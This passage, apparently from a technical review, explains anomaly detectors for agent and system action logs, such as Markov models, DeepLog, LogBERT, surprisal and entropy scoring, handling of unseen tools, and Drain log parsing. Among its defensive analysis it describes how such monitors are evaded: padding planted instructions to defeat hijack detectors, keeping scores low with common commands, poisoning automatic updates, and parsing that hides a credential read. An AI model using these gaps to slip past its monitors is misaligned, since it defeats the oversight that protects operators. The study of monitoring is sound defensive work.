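αₜ(*j*) = *b*ⱼ(*x*ₜ) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(*i*) *a*ᵢⱼ

The sum of αₜ(*j*) over all states is the probability of the trace so far. Dividing it by the sum from the previous step gives the probability of the latest action given the earlier ones, which we can use to compute the action's surprisal.

Here is an invented model with two states, "working" and "checking". The agent starts in "working". At each step, it stays there with probability 0.8 and moves to "checking" with probability 0.2. Once in "checking", it stays with probability 0.6. While working, it lists with probability 0.2, reads with 0.4 and edits with 0.4. While checking, it reads with probability 0.2, tests with 0.5 and commits with 0.3. The trace to score is read, read, test.

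1. After the first read, α is 0.4 for working and 0 for checking.
2. After the second read, α is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128 for working and 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016 for checking, a total of 0.144.
3. After the test, α is 0 for working and (0.128 × 0.2 + 0.016 × 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.0176 for checking.

The test therefore had probability 0.0176 / 0.144 = 0.12, or 3.03 bits.

Hidden states can carry information from earlier in a sequence than a fixed window of recent actions can. Suppose the agent often reads several files between a test and a commit. After three reads, a third-order Markov model can't use whether the agent tested its last edit to predict the next action. An HMM with separate states for "untested", "testing" and "tested" can retain that information through any number of reads, if training finds such states.

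*Intrusion Detection using Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (Xu and Shelton, 2014) describes earlier work in which Yeung and Ding trained an HMM on normal system events and compared the likelihood of each new sequence with a threshold. Chandola and colleagues instead use the HMM to find the single most likely path of states and score the transitions along it. This score leaves out how likely each state was to produce its action, which the forward recursion includes.

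Xu and Shelton's own model also accounts for time. In the simplest model of this kind, the waiting time in a state follows an exponential distribution, so a step's likelihood depends on both how long it took and what came next. Such a model could give a high surprisal to a familiar sequence that ran at an unfamiliar pace. In system logs, all calls within one tick of the computer's clock get the same time stamp, so Xu and Shelton had to develop a training method that uses the order of those calls without knowing their exact times.

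### DeepLog: predicting the next event

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) replaced the table of counts with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and retains information from earlier elements. A parser first reduces each log message to its event type, so "Took 0.61 seconds to deallocate network" becomes "Took * seconds to deallocate network". The number of types is fixed because a program contains a fixed number of statements that print log messages.

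DeepLog's network takes the latest *h* event types and gives a probability to each possible next type. In training, DeepLog slides a window along normal logs and adjusts the network to reduce the average surprisal of the type that actually came next. When it checks a new log, it uses only the ranking of the probabilities, accepting an event if its type is among the *g* most likely and flagging it otherwise. Du and colleagues justify accepting several candidates with the example of a program connecting to a host, where both "Waiting for * to respond" and "Connected to *" are normal next messages.

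DeepLog was trained on 4,855 normal sessions from the logs of HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines, and tested on 553,366 normal and 15,200 abnormal ones. It predicted each event from the previous 10 (*h* = 10) and accepted any of the 9 most likely events (*g* = 9). It missed 619 abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged 833 normal ones, with a reported F1 score of 0.96. These logs have only 29 event types, so DeepLog accepted nearly a third of them at every step.

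A first-order Markov model did almost as well. It missed 739 abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged 1,360, for an F1 of 0.94, so most of what DeepLog detected could be detected from the latest event alone. The Markov model got much worse with longer histories, while DeepLog stayed stable. DeepLog's advantage was a little larger on two sets of logs from OpenStack, a system for running virtual machines, where it scored 0.98 and 0.97 against the Markov model's 0.95 and 0.91.

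A second part of DeepLog checks the values that the parser removed, including the time since the previous message. For each event type, another network predicts the next set of values. DeepLog flags the event if the prediction error is outside the range found on held-out normal logs.

DeepLog predates LLM agents by several years, but researchers still use it as a baseline, usually reporting lower scores than the original paper did. *ContraLog* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.76 for it on HDFS. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of computer failures, first measured an F1 of 0.913 on its own data, but the normal test sequences had also been in the training set. With separate test data, the score fell to 0.698. The test set had 120 incidents, half of them anomalous. The published precision and recall imply that DeepLog flagged 52 of the 60 anomalous incidents and 37 of the 60 normal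 ones.

### LogBERT: filling in the blanks

A next-event model scores each event using only the events before it. *LogBERT* (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021) also uses the events after it, with a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. During training, LogBERT replaces a random share of the events in a normal log with blanks and learns to predict the missing events from those on both sides.

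LogBERT's second training goal is to place normal sequences close together. LogBERT adds a symbol to the start of each sequence, and the network computes an embedding for that symbol to represent the whole sequence. Training pulls these embeddings towards their common centre.

To check a new sequence, LogBERT again blanks out a random share of the events. As in DeepLog, a blanked event counts as anomalous if it is not among the *g* most likely candidates. LogBERT flags a sequence with more than *r* anomalous events. Guo and colleagues tune *g* and *r* on a small validation set.

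In the LogBERT paper's tests, LogBERT had an F1 of 0.82 on HDFS, 0.91 on BGL and 0.97 on Thunderbird, compared with 0.77, 0.86 and 0.93 for DeepLog. The attraction towards the centre helped mainly on HDFS, where LogBERT's F1 was 0.78 without it. It worked poorly as the only training goal, with an F1 of 0.05 on HDFS and about 0.5 on the other two datasets.

The chain rule doesn't apply to LogBERT. Each probability depends on later events as well as earlier ones, so multiplying them does not give the probability of the sequence. LogBERT can also flag a different action than a left-to-right model would. If it blanked out the edit in run X, it would have to predict the missing action in "list, read, blank, commit". In every normal run a test comes directly before the commit, so the edit might get a low probability. A live monitor loses part of the benefit of using later events, because none have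 happened yet when an agent is about to act.

Random blanking can also leave an odd event without a score of its own. *LAnoBERT* (2021) avoids this by blanking out every position in turn, which requires one pass through the network per event. It then aggregates only the highest of these scores. To save time, it stores the result for each sequence and looks it up when the same sequence occurs again.

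### From step scores to a trace score

An operator usually wants one score per trace, but the way step scores are combined can change which trace looks most anomalous. The table compares four ways of combining scores from the smoothed Markov model. The last row is the long trace from the discussion of window length, with forty edits and forty tests.

| Trace | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Highest mean over 3 consecutive steps |
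|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.81 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| B | 8.14 | 1.36 | 2.32 | 1.55 |
| C | 7.14 | 1.43 | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| X | 5.81 | 1.94 | 3.32 | 1.94 |
| Forty edits and tests | 134.37 | 1.64 | 2.32 | 1.88 |

The sum is the surprisal of the whole trace, but it grows with every step. It ranks run X below the normal runs B and C because X is shorter. It gives the endless editing and testing a very high score, but it would also give one to any long, legitimate task.

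The mean removes the effect of length and ranks run X highest, but many ordinary steps can dilute one surprising step. If a commit without a test came after 99 steps that averaged 1.20 bits, the mean would be 1.22 bits, lower than for the normal run C. *Trajectory Guard* had the same problem when it averaged embeddings.

The maximum finds a single bad step however long the trace is, but it gives the endless loop the same score as runs B and C. It also raises more false alarms as traces get longer, because every step is another chance for one. DeepLog has this problem in its tests because it flags a session if it flags any event in it. With *g* = 5, the network's candidates included 99.8% of normal events in HDFS. The sessions there average 19 events, so if misses were independent, about 4% of normal sessions would raise an alarm. Guo and colleagues cut the BGL log into sequences that average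 562 events. At the same rate of misses, 68% of normal sequences of that length would raise an alarm.

As a compromise, the detector can average the latest few steps in a moving window and keep the highest average. In the table, this ranks both run X and the loop above all the normal runs. It can still miss an attack whose odd steps are further apart than the window is long. LogBERT flags a sequence only if it has more than *r* anomalous events, which tolerates isolated misses. LAnoBERT uses the highest scores, which limits dilution by normal steps. Both rules ignore where in the trace the odd steps are.

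No way of combining the step scores can recover information they lack. *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection* (Yoon, Mohan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a device that uploads an image. Malicious code waits for the upload to finish, then runs the same routine again to send the image to the attacker's server. One upload also follows another in normal use, so a model that uses only the last few steps does not flag the second upload.

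Yoon and colleagues count how often each system call occurs in a run and compare the counts with those from groups of normal runs. The second upload changes the counts, so this method can detect it. But the method may miss a small change in order, such as two swapped calls, so Yoon and colleagues recommend using both kinds of detector.

### When every continuation is improbable

Normal behaviour can have a low probability. Suppose an agent answers questions with 64 lookup tools and uses each of them equally often. Every lookup has a probability of 1/64, or a surprisal of 6 bits, which is more than the 3.32 bits for run X's untested commit. An alarm threshold of 5 bits would flag every lookup and miss the commit. *Dynamically Modelling Heterogeneous Higher-Order Interactions for Malicious Behavior Detection in Event Logs* (2021) notes similarly that when elements are drawn at random from a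 set, each becomes less probable as the set grows without becoming anomalous.

The correction is to subtract the surprisal that the model predicts on average at that point. This average is the entropy of its distribution over next actions:

H = −Σ P(*x* | past) log₂ P(*x* | past)

The sum runs over all possible next actions *x*. The corrected score is the surprisal minus the entropy H. If the model is accurate, the corrected scores of normal steps average zero. For the 64 lookup tools, the entropy is 6 bits and every lookup scores exactly zero.

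In the running example, the entropy after an edit is 2.16 bits, so the commit in run X has a corrected score of 3.32 − 2.16 = 1.16 bits. No step in runs A, B or C scores above zero. The return from testing to editing in run B has a surprisal of 2.32 bits, which equals the entropy after a test, so its corrected score is zero.

DeepLog's rank rule also addresses this problem, since an improbable action can still rank high. The next table compares the two approaches. Its last row is an invented case in which one continuation has a probability of 99% and a legitimate alternative has the remaining 1%.

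| Step | Surprisal | Entropy | Corrected score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit after edit | 3.32 | 2.16 | 1.16 | tied for 2nd to 6th |
| Edit after test | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0.00 | 2nd |
| One of 64 equal lookups | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 | tied for 1st to 64th |
| The 1% alternative | 6.64 | 0.08 | 6.56 | 2nd |

The rank rule works poorly when the number of normal continuations varies, because it uses the same *g* at every point. With *g* = 9, it would reject 55 of the 64 lookups. Du and colleagues suggest setting *g* to the largest number of branches at any point in the normal workflow, which here would be 64. But if the agent has no more than 64 possible actions, the rule would then accept every action at every point.

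For the coding agent, the same advice gives *g* = 2, since no action has more than two recorded successors. After an edit, a test ranks first and the other five symbols tie for second, so whether the program flags run X depends on how it breaks ties. A neural network rarely produces exact ties, but it may rank continuations it has never seen by tiny differences that mean very little.

The rank rule accepts the 1% alternative, while the corrected score would probably raise a false alarm. But the rank rule would also accept a second-ranked action with a probability of one in a million.

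A third approach computes a tail probability by adding up the probabilities of all the actions that are no more likely than the one observed. A small tail probability means that the model gives nearly all its probability to more likely actions. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) calls an observation an anomaly if and only if its tail probability is below a chosen level, and *Anomaly detection using surprisals* builds a general method on the same idea. Each of the 64 lookups has a tail probability of 1, and the 1% alternative has a tail probability of 0.01. Smoothing on three runs spreads half the probability over steps that never happened, so the untested commit has a tail probability of 0.5, which is too high to suggest an anomaly. With a hundred copies of each run, its tail probability would be 0.012.

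The entropy correction depends on the model estimating its uncertainty accurately. An overconfident model computes too low an entropy, so its ordinary prediction errors look like anomalies. The 2021 paper on event logs uses tail probabilities, then standardises the scores separately for each type of event by subtracting that type's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. This compensates for a model that predicts some types better than others.

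A threshold on high scores also misses runs that are too predictable. Suppose an agent usually follows one read with another. If it gets stuck and reads the same file for an hour, every step has a low surprisal, and the mean for the run falls as the loop continues. The sum of the corrected scores becomes increasingly negative, so a detector can catch this behaviour only if it also flags runs that score too low.

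## What happens when an agent does something the detector has never seen?

Suppose someone gives the coding agent a linter, a program that checks source code for likely mistakes without running it. In its next run, the agent performs list, read, lint, edit, test, commit. The linter changes no files, and the agent still tests its edit before committing it, so the run is at least as careful as run A. But both kinds of detector find it about as odd as run X, in which the agent skipped the test:

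| Measure | Run X (no test) | Run with "lint" |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown windows, k = 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Highest surprisal (bits) | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Mean surprisal | 1.94 | 1.88 |
| Highest mean over 3 consecutive steps | 1.94 | 2.36 |
| Highest surprisal minus entropy | 1.16 | 1.00 |

The three unknown windows are the ones that contain "lint". With windows of length k, each action in the middle of a trace appears in k windows, so one new action makes k windows unknown. With windows of length 6 and a locality frame of 20, a single new action produces 6 mismatches, or 30% of the frame.

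The smoothed Markov model includes an "unknown" symbol, so it can give "lint" a probability. After a read, the model has four real and six imaginary observations, one of which is for "unknown". The step to "lint" therefore has a probability of 1/10 and scores 3.32 bits, the same as the untested commit. The next step scores 2.58 bits because the model has no data on what follows an unknown action and gives all six symbols the same probability. The other three steps score the same as in run A.

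More data of the same kind would not help. If the log contained each normal run a hundred times, the step to "lint" and the untested commit would still score the same, at 8.67 bits each.

Both steps have a count of zero, but for different reasons. In runs A, B and C, the agent had four chances to commit straight after an edit and never did, whereas it couldn't lint because the tool wasn't there. A zero count is evidence about the agent's habits only if the agent could have taken the action. A record of which tools were available at each point would let a monitor distinguish the two cases, but it wouldn't show whether the new tool was harmless.

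### What probability should an unseen action have?

A detector can give an action it has never seen a probability of zero. Every trace with a new action then gets the same infinite surprisal, so the detector can't rank such traces or take account of anything else that happened in them. If calls with zero probability are blocked, the agent can do only what it has done before. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a similar rule for a guard built with the proof assistant Lean. The guard blocks calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands. These calls made up 13% of those it blocked on one benchmark.

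A second option is to give anything new a small, fixed probability. In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) tried to use the names of Unix commands to detect people using someone else's account. One of their six detectors puts each user's rare and unseen commands into a group called "other", and gives a step to this group a probability of 0.00001. This is 1% divided by 1,000, because about 1% of a user's commands are rare and there are roughly 1,000 rare commands.

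A probability of 0.00001 is a surprisal of 16.6 bits. About 6.6 bits come from the fact that something rare happened, and the other 10 from which of the 1,000 rare commands it was. Those 10 bits depend on how many unseen actions there could be. 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the commands on a Unix system, but there is no sensible number for the arguments of a shell tool.

The size of the floor can decide which trace looks worse. With a probability of 0.00001 for "lint" and no other change, the run's mean surprisal is 4.54 bits, more than twice run X's. With a probability of 0.2, it is 1.68 bits, less than run X's. Gale and Sampson write in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* that the related habit of adding small constants to the counts to avoid zeros lacks "principled justification" and can give wildly inaccurate estimates.

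A third option is to replace every unseen action with one shared "unknown" symbol and estimate its probability from data. To do this, the designer also replaces rare actions in the training logs with the symbol, so that the model can count how often it occurs and what follows it. The designer then doesn't have to guess how many unseen actions exist. But the model can't distinguish between unseen actions, so a new linter and a new tool that deletes all backups get the same score.

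The shared symbol also becomes less surprising as new actions become more common. Suppose that the training logs contain 400 reads and that a rare action followed 100 of them. The smoothed probability of "unknown" after a read is then 101/406, a surprisal of 2.0 bits. Deleting the backups with a new tool would score only 2 bits, while a commit without a test could still score over 8. An agent that often uses new tools would therefore make the detector ignore new tools, including harmful ones.

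The detector must also assign a probability to the action that follows the new one. *Predicting Sequences of User Actions* (Davison and Hirsh, 1998) presents a program that predicts a user's next shell command from the latest one. It also tracks how common each command is overall, and starts from those frequencies when predicting what follows a command it has not seen before. For the coding agent, 4 of the 18 recorded actions are edits, so an edit after "lint" would score 2.17 bits instead of 2.58. This is a small improvement, and it doesn't change the score of "lint" itself.

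If a trace contains many unseen actions, a model of transitions has few known transitions to score. The detector with the "other" group therefore stops using transitions when more than 20% of the commands in a block of 100 are in that group, and instead scores the block by how common each command is, regardless of order. This happened for 8% of the data.

### Unknown tools in trained detectors

Another reason a neural network can handle a shared "unknown" symbol badly is that it may never have seen the symbol in training. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, using AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent traces with 103 tools. They trained their detectors on both normal and attacked traces, so the detectors learn to recognise attacks instead of modelling only normal behaviour.

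Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appears in the normal training traces. They lowered coverage by hiding a random selection of tool names at test time and left everything else in the traces unchanged. The table compares full coverage with zero coverage. The thresholds were set to flag 80% of the attacked traces in training.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
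|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only, such as the number of calls and the length of results | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Recurrent network that reads the tools in order | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The best detector at full coverage was therefore the worst at zero coverage. The change was gradual, and the rankings crossed between 78% and 48% coverage. When about half of an agent's calls go to new tools, knowing the order of the tools no longer gives the network an advantage over the simpler detectors.

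Every tool in the training traces was known, so the network never learned an embedding for "unknown". Training only shrank that embedding, through a penalty on large weights. At test time, unknown tools therefore gave the network an input unlike any it had learned from. Abbasi and colleagues examined this in a related test by leaving one domain, such as banking, and all its tools out of training. For normal traces from the unseen domain, the network's tool inputs raised the log-odds of an attack by 6.5 on average relative to normal training traces, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700.

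The detector with tool counts has a similar problem. If all the tools in a trace are new to the detector, its counts are all zero, just as they would be if the agent had used no tools. The detector had learned to treat the absence of certain tools as a sign of an attack, so the zeros contributed more to the attack score than the tool counts from at least 85% of training traces did.

A simple remedy is to give each tool in the training traces a 20% chance of being replaced with "unknown", so that the network learns what to do with the symbol. This kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC was 0.943 with all tools known and 0.794 with none. Random replacement prevents most of the false alarms, but it can't restore the information in the names. With no tools known, the network ranked traces worse than the detector that ignored tool names from the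 start.

Ignoring the names has its own weakness. The behavioural detector relied mainly on the length of the tools' results, which an attacker can change by adding text to a planted instruction. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in a test with all tools known. The detector that combines tool counts with the same behavioural features then flagged 3% of attacks, down from 77%, and the network flagged 0%, down from 68%. The researchers did not test whether the longer instructions would still have fooled the agent.

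### Estimating how much the log has missed

The share of new actions to expect can be estimated from the log itself. The total probability of everything that has not yet occurred is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate, which Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, sets out, needs only two numbers:

P(next item is new) ≈ N₁ / n

N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, and n is the number of observations. Hsu explains the formula as a leave-one-out test. We remove one observation from the log and check whether its type still appears in the rest. The type is missing only if it occurred exactly once. If we repeat this for every observation, the share whose type would have been new is N₁/n.

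The algebra gives the same answer. In n independent draws, an action with probability *p* occurs exactly once with probability n*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all actions and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the probability that an action is absent from n − 1 draws and then appears in the next. On average, the estimate therefore equals the expected missing mass for a log with one fewer observation. In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire accordingly call it nearly unbiased and derive a confidence interval for the missing mass.

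The estimate works for windows as well as for single actions. In runs A, B and C, it depends strongly on the window length:

| Window length | Windows in the log | Distinct windows | Seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 33% |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 56% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The agent has performed every action at least three times, but a third of new windows of length three and all new windows of length five would still be mismatches. A window matcher would therefore raise alarms on normal work, even though an operator who checked only the list of actions would conclude that three runs were enough.

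One new action produces several new windows at once, so overlapping windows are not independent. Leaving out one whole run at a time and comparing it with the others avoids this problem. Runs B and C together contain all of run A's windows of length three, but run B has two windows that neither A nor C contains, and run C has two that neither A nor B contains. A detector that flagged any mismatch would therefore flag two of the three normal runs. With hundreds of runs, this procedure would give an operator a useful forecast of the false-positive rate.

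The forecast holds only as long as the agent and its tools stay the same. Good-Turing estimates how much of the existing behaviour the log has missed, but it does not account for changes in that behaviour. The estimate for single actions was 0%, but the next run contained "lint" because someone had installed a linter in the meantime. A new version of a program can also log messages that no earlier version could print.

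Schonlau and colleagues provide some evidence that a threshold set on old data can work poorly on new data. They asked the developers of four detectors to aim for a false-positive rate of 1%. On later data from the same users, the actual rates were 1.4%, 3.2%, 5.0% and 6.7%. The false alarms often came in long runs, as one would expect if a user had started a new kind of work, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

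### Why the vocabulary keeps growing

A longer log contains more distinct actions. In many collections of text, the number of distinct words follows Heaps' law:

V(n) = K × n^β

V(n) is the number of distinct words among the first n, and K and β are constants that depend on the collection, with β between 0 and 1. The curve flattens but never stops rising. The chance that the next word is new is the curve's slope, β × V(n) / n.

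Suppose an agent's actions follow this law with K = 10 and β = 0.5. After 10,000 actions, the log contains 1,000 distinct actions, and the next action has a 5% chance of being new. After a million actions, the log contains 10,000 distinct actions, and the chance is 0.5%. The operator has to collect a hundred times as much data to cut the novelty rate tenfold. Even at 0.5%, about 3% of windows of length six would contain a new action if the new actions were spread evenly.

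*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent traces, gives a rough idea of how this looks for tools. It reports that agents used 1,357 different tools in the first release of 500 traces and 1,954 in the current release of 1,000. Doubling the number of traces increased the number of tools by 44%, which corresponds to a β of 0.53 because the traces have about the same number of turns in both releases.

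This is weak evidence about real agents, because the traces are synthetic. A program drew the tools from a prepared pool, which Li and colleagues enlarged from 1,575 to 2,084 tools between the releases. Designers largely choose how many different tools a benchmark includes. R-Judge, an older collection, has 148 tools in 564 cases, and RAS-Eval has 34 in over 4,000 sessions.

A detector may not recognise new tasks even when the set of tools is small. The 34 tools in RAS-Eval serve 80 tasks, and different tasks use different subsets. Zavrak found that a detector using tool names and a few other simple features had an AUROC of 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but only 0.640 on unseen tasks.

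The problem is worse for windows of actions, because V symbols give V^k possible windows of length k. Adding "lint" to the coding agent's five actions raises the number of possible windows of length three from 125 to 216. With 34 tools the number is 39,304, and with 2,084 tools it is about 9 billion. A typical session in ATBench has only two or three tool calls. A session with three calls contains one window of length three, so a thousand such sessions could cover at most 1,000 of those 9 billion windows.

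A detector doesn't need to see every possible window, since most would never occur in practice, but its designer can't know in advance which ones are normal. Even for system calls, Marteau considers it impractical to use every possible window of n calls as a feature once n exceeds four or five. With 300 different calls, there are 8.1 billion possible windows of four.

### How often real logs contain something new

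Davison and Hirsh collected the shell histories of 77 people, most of them computer science students, over two to six months. The average user ran over 2,000 commands, of which 77 were distinct. They recorded the names of the commands but not their arguments.

Abbasi and colleagues measured tool coverage for agents, which gives comparable figures. They used AgentDrift and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents with email, banking, travel and messaging tools encounter planted instructions. The table shows the share of actions that were new in each setting.

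| Log | What is new in the test | Share of actions that were new |
|---|---|---|
| Shell histories | Each command, compared with that user's earlier ones | 8.4% for the average user, 3.6% of all commands |
| AgentDrift | Tasks | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks | 2.4% |
| AgentDojo, after training on AgentDrift | Tasks, tools and agents | 92.5% |

The two figures for shell histories differ because the first counts each user equally, and short histories contain proportionally more new commands. Heaps' law predicts this decline in the share of new commands as a history grows. Both figures overstate the novelty a trained detector would face because they include the start of each history, where almost every command is new. They also include typing errors. In one published extract, a user types "emasc" and then "emacs", and an exact matcher would treat "emasc" as a new action.

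If new commands occurred independently at random, 20% of windows of length six would contain at least one at a rate of 3.6%, and 41% would at a rate of 8.4%. New commands probably cluster, which would reduce the number of affected windows.

For the agents, a change of tools mattered far more than a change of task. All tasks within a domain of AgentDrift share the same tools, so new tasks introduced no new tool names. But only 7 of the 67 tools in AgentDojo also occur in AgentDrift, and about 70% of the AgentDojo traces contained none of the tools the detectors had been trained on. An operator who trains a detector on someone else's agents could see similar rates. Coverage can also be misleadingly high, because a shell tool counts as known even when the agent passes it an unusual command.

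Differences between users follow the same pattern. In the data that Schonlau and colleagues collected from 50 users, almost half of the distinct commands were each run by only one user, but these commands made up 3.0% of the log. Commands run by five or fewer users made up 8.3%.

### When novelty is evidence

New actions are useful evidence of an attack if they are much more common in attacks than in normal runs. In Dang's customer-service scenario, 42% of the multi-step attacks ended with a tool that never appeared in the benign logs. If 1% of normal runs also used a new tool, new tools would be 42 times as common in those attacks as in normal runs. If 20% of normal runs did, they would be only about twice as common, and an alarm would be weak evidence of an attack.

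Novelty is therefore most informative for an agent with a narrow job and a stable set of tools. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system for agents that can be restricted in this way. The system records legitimate executions and aims to block any tool call that takes an action outside them. It checks each call together with the sources of its arguments and the agent's history, so even a call to a familiar tool can fall outside the record. The same rule would block much of the normal work of an agent that does open-ended research or writes its own tools.

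The shell data show how far novelty alone can go. The simplest of the detectors that Schonlau and colleagues compared, called "uniqueness", ignores the order of commands. For each command that the user has never run before, it adds

1 − U_k / U

to the score, where U_k is the number of users who have run command *k* and U is the number of all users. If 45 of 50 users have run the command, it adds 0.1. If nobody has, it adds 1. Familiar commands reduce the score, and the detector divides the total by the number of commands in the block.

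This weighting partly solves the linter problem. If most of an operator's other coding agents already use a linter, its first appearance in this agent's log adds little to the score. But a tool that no agent has used before still gets the highest possible value even if it is harmless, and an attacker can use popular tools.

To test the detectors, Schonlau and colleagues inserted blocks of commands from 20 other people into the 50 users' logs. Uniqueness raised false alarms on 1.4% of normal blocks and missed 60.6% of the inserted ones. Other detectors missed fewer blocks at their own thresholds, but raised more false alarms. At equal false-positive rates between 1% and 5%, uniqueness missed the fewest. The intruders in this test were ordinary users doing their own work, so the result shows that people differ in their choice of commands. Someone trying to imitate the victim would be harder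 to find.

This detector missed one of the inserted intruders, who repeated the sequence `sed`, `ln`, `sh` for several hundred commands. The uniqueness score was low because the victim had used all three commands before. The detectors that use transitions gave the same blocks high scores because the victim had never gone from `sed` to `ln` or from `ln` to `sh`. Run X has the same form, with four familiar actions and one unfamiliar transition.

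After a false alarm, an operator can add the new action to the record so that it does not cause another one. Doing this automatically is risky, because an attack that raises no alarm will also enter the record. Schonlau and colleagues describe an intruder who mostly uses common commands to keep the score low, so the detector accepts a few unusual commands as normal. Their uniqueness detector therefore flags blocks that score above 0.23 but learns only from those below −0.05. Despite some risk of contamination, updating improved this detector and the one with the "other" group, but two of the remaining four did better without updating.

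## Can raw actions be reduced to a fixed set of categories?

The most common way to handle an open vocabulary is to map each raw action to one of a fixed set of event types, then apply a window store or a probabilistic model to the types. Suppose the coding agent's monitor puts both the linter and the test suite under "check". The run that began with list, read, lint then contains no unknown symbol, and the number of unknown length-three windows falls from 3 of 4 to 2 of 4. Those two are still unknown because the mapping keeps the order of actions, and the agent had never run a check straight after a read.

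### One action at three levels

Suppose an agent runs the shell command `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints a file of access keys for Amazon's cloud services. It then calls the tool `send_email` with the address `kim@example.org` and a message that contains the keys. A monitor can reduce these two actions at several levels:

| Level | Shell command | Tool call | What the level hides |
|---|---|---|---|
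| Tool name | shell | send_email | The program and the file; the recipient and the message |
| Tool name and argument types | shell: cat, path | send_email: address, text | Which file; which recipient; what the message contains |
| Purpose | reads a credential file | sends data to an outsider | Which credentials; which outsider; what data |

Tool names can be enough when each tool, unlike a shell, does one specific job. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces customer-service traces to tool names, which leaves 17 types of action for an airline, 18 for a shop and 42 for a telecom company. With 42 types, there are only 74,088 possible windows of three actions.

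*State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a parsing agent for OpenStack logs. The agent replaces arguments (times, identifiers, network addresses and numbers) with placeholders that name their types. It saves the original values separately so that a second detector can still check them, as DeepLog's value networks and Praetor's guards do.

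Purpose is the hardest level to compute. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) groups actions by intent, such as read, write or share, and infers the intent from metadata such as the method name and resource type. It does not use the content, so an email with meeting notes and an email with stolen keys would both count as "share". Reading the content would separate them, but this requires a way to interpret it. A single label also fits badly when one shell command does two things, such as printing a file and then deleting a folder.

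### How Drain finds event types

For ordinary program logs, the logging statements in the source code already define the event types. Monitoring teams often can't see that code, so they use a parser to recover the types from the messages. Many later parsers build on Drain, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Drain*. The original, as *System Log Parsing* (2022) describes it, sorts messages in a tree of fixed depth, first by their length and then by their first few words. The steps below follow the extended version in *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2018):

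1. Replace obvious variables, such as network addresses, using patterns that the operator supplies.
2. Count the words and go to the branch for messages of that length.
3. Choose a sub-branch by the first word, or by the last word if only the first contains digits. If both contain digits, use a shared sub-branch. (If neither does, punctuation marks decide in the same way.)
4. Compare the message with every template on the sub-branch. The similarity is the share of the template's fixed words that the message repeats in the same positions.
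5. If the best similarity reaches that template's threshold, add the message to the template and replace any words that differ with a wildcard. Otherwise, make the message a new template.

Each template has its own threshold, which rises as the template acquires wildcards:

threshold = min(1, *s* + 0.5 × log_b(η + 1))

Here *s* is half the share of words without digits in the template's first message, and η is the number of words replaced so far. The base *b* is the larger of 2 and one more than the number of words with digits. Drain accepts loose matches early on, because it hasn't yet identified which words are variable, and requires closer matches later.

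Here are three invented messages in order of arrival:

| Message | Template compared | Similarity | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read file notes_01 | none | – | – | New template |
| Agent read file notes_02 | Agent read file notes_01 | 3/4 | 0.375 | Template becomes "Agent read file *" |
| Agent read secret key_07 | Agent read file * | 2/3 | 0.875 | New template |

Drain separates the message about the secret key from the messages about notes. But if the message about the key had come second, its similarity to the first message would have been 2/4, above the threshold of 0.375. The template would have become "Agent read * *", which the third message would also have matched. All three actions would then have been the same event type, and no detector working on event types could have detected that the agent had read a key.

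In tests by its developers, He and colleagues, the log parser Drain was the most accurate of six parsers on all 11 sets of logs, with accuracy between 0.92 and 1.00. For the BGL supercomputer logs, the operator had to supply only one pattern, whereas describing every event type by hand would have required 376.

Shell commands are a harder case because they don't come from a list of logging statements. They also vary in length, so `rm a.txt` and `rm a.txt b.txt` go to different branches in step 2, and deleting one file becomes a different type from deleting two. Drain can optionally merge similar templates of different lengths, but the operator has to set a threshold.

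### What parsing errors do to a detector

*Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (Khan, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive assumption that better parsing leads to better detection. It combined 13 parsers with seven detectors, including DeepLog, and used logs from programs with public source code so that each parser's templates could be compared with the true ones. The most informative data were 15,295 sessions from HDFS, 269 of them abnormal. The two other datasets provide little evidence because the Hadoop test data had 11 logs, only one of them normal, and no detector found any of the four anomalies in the OpenStack logs.

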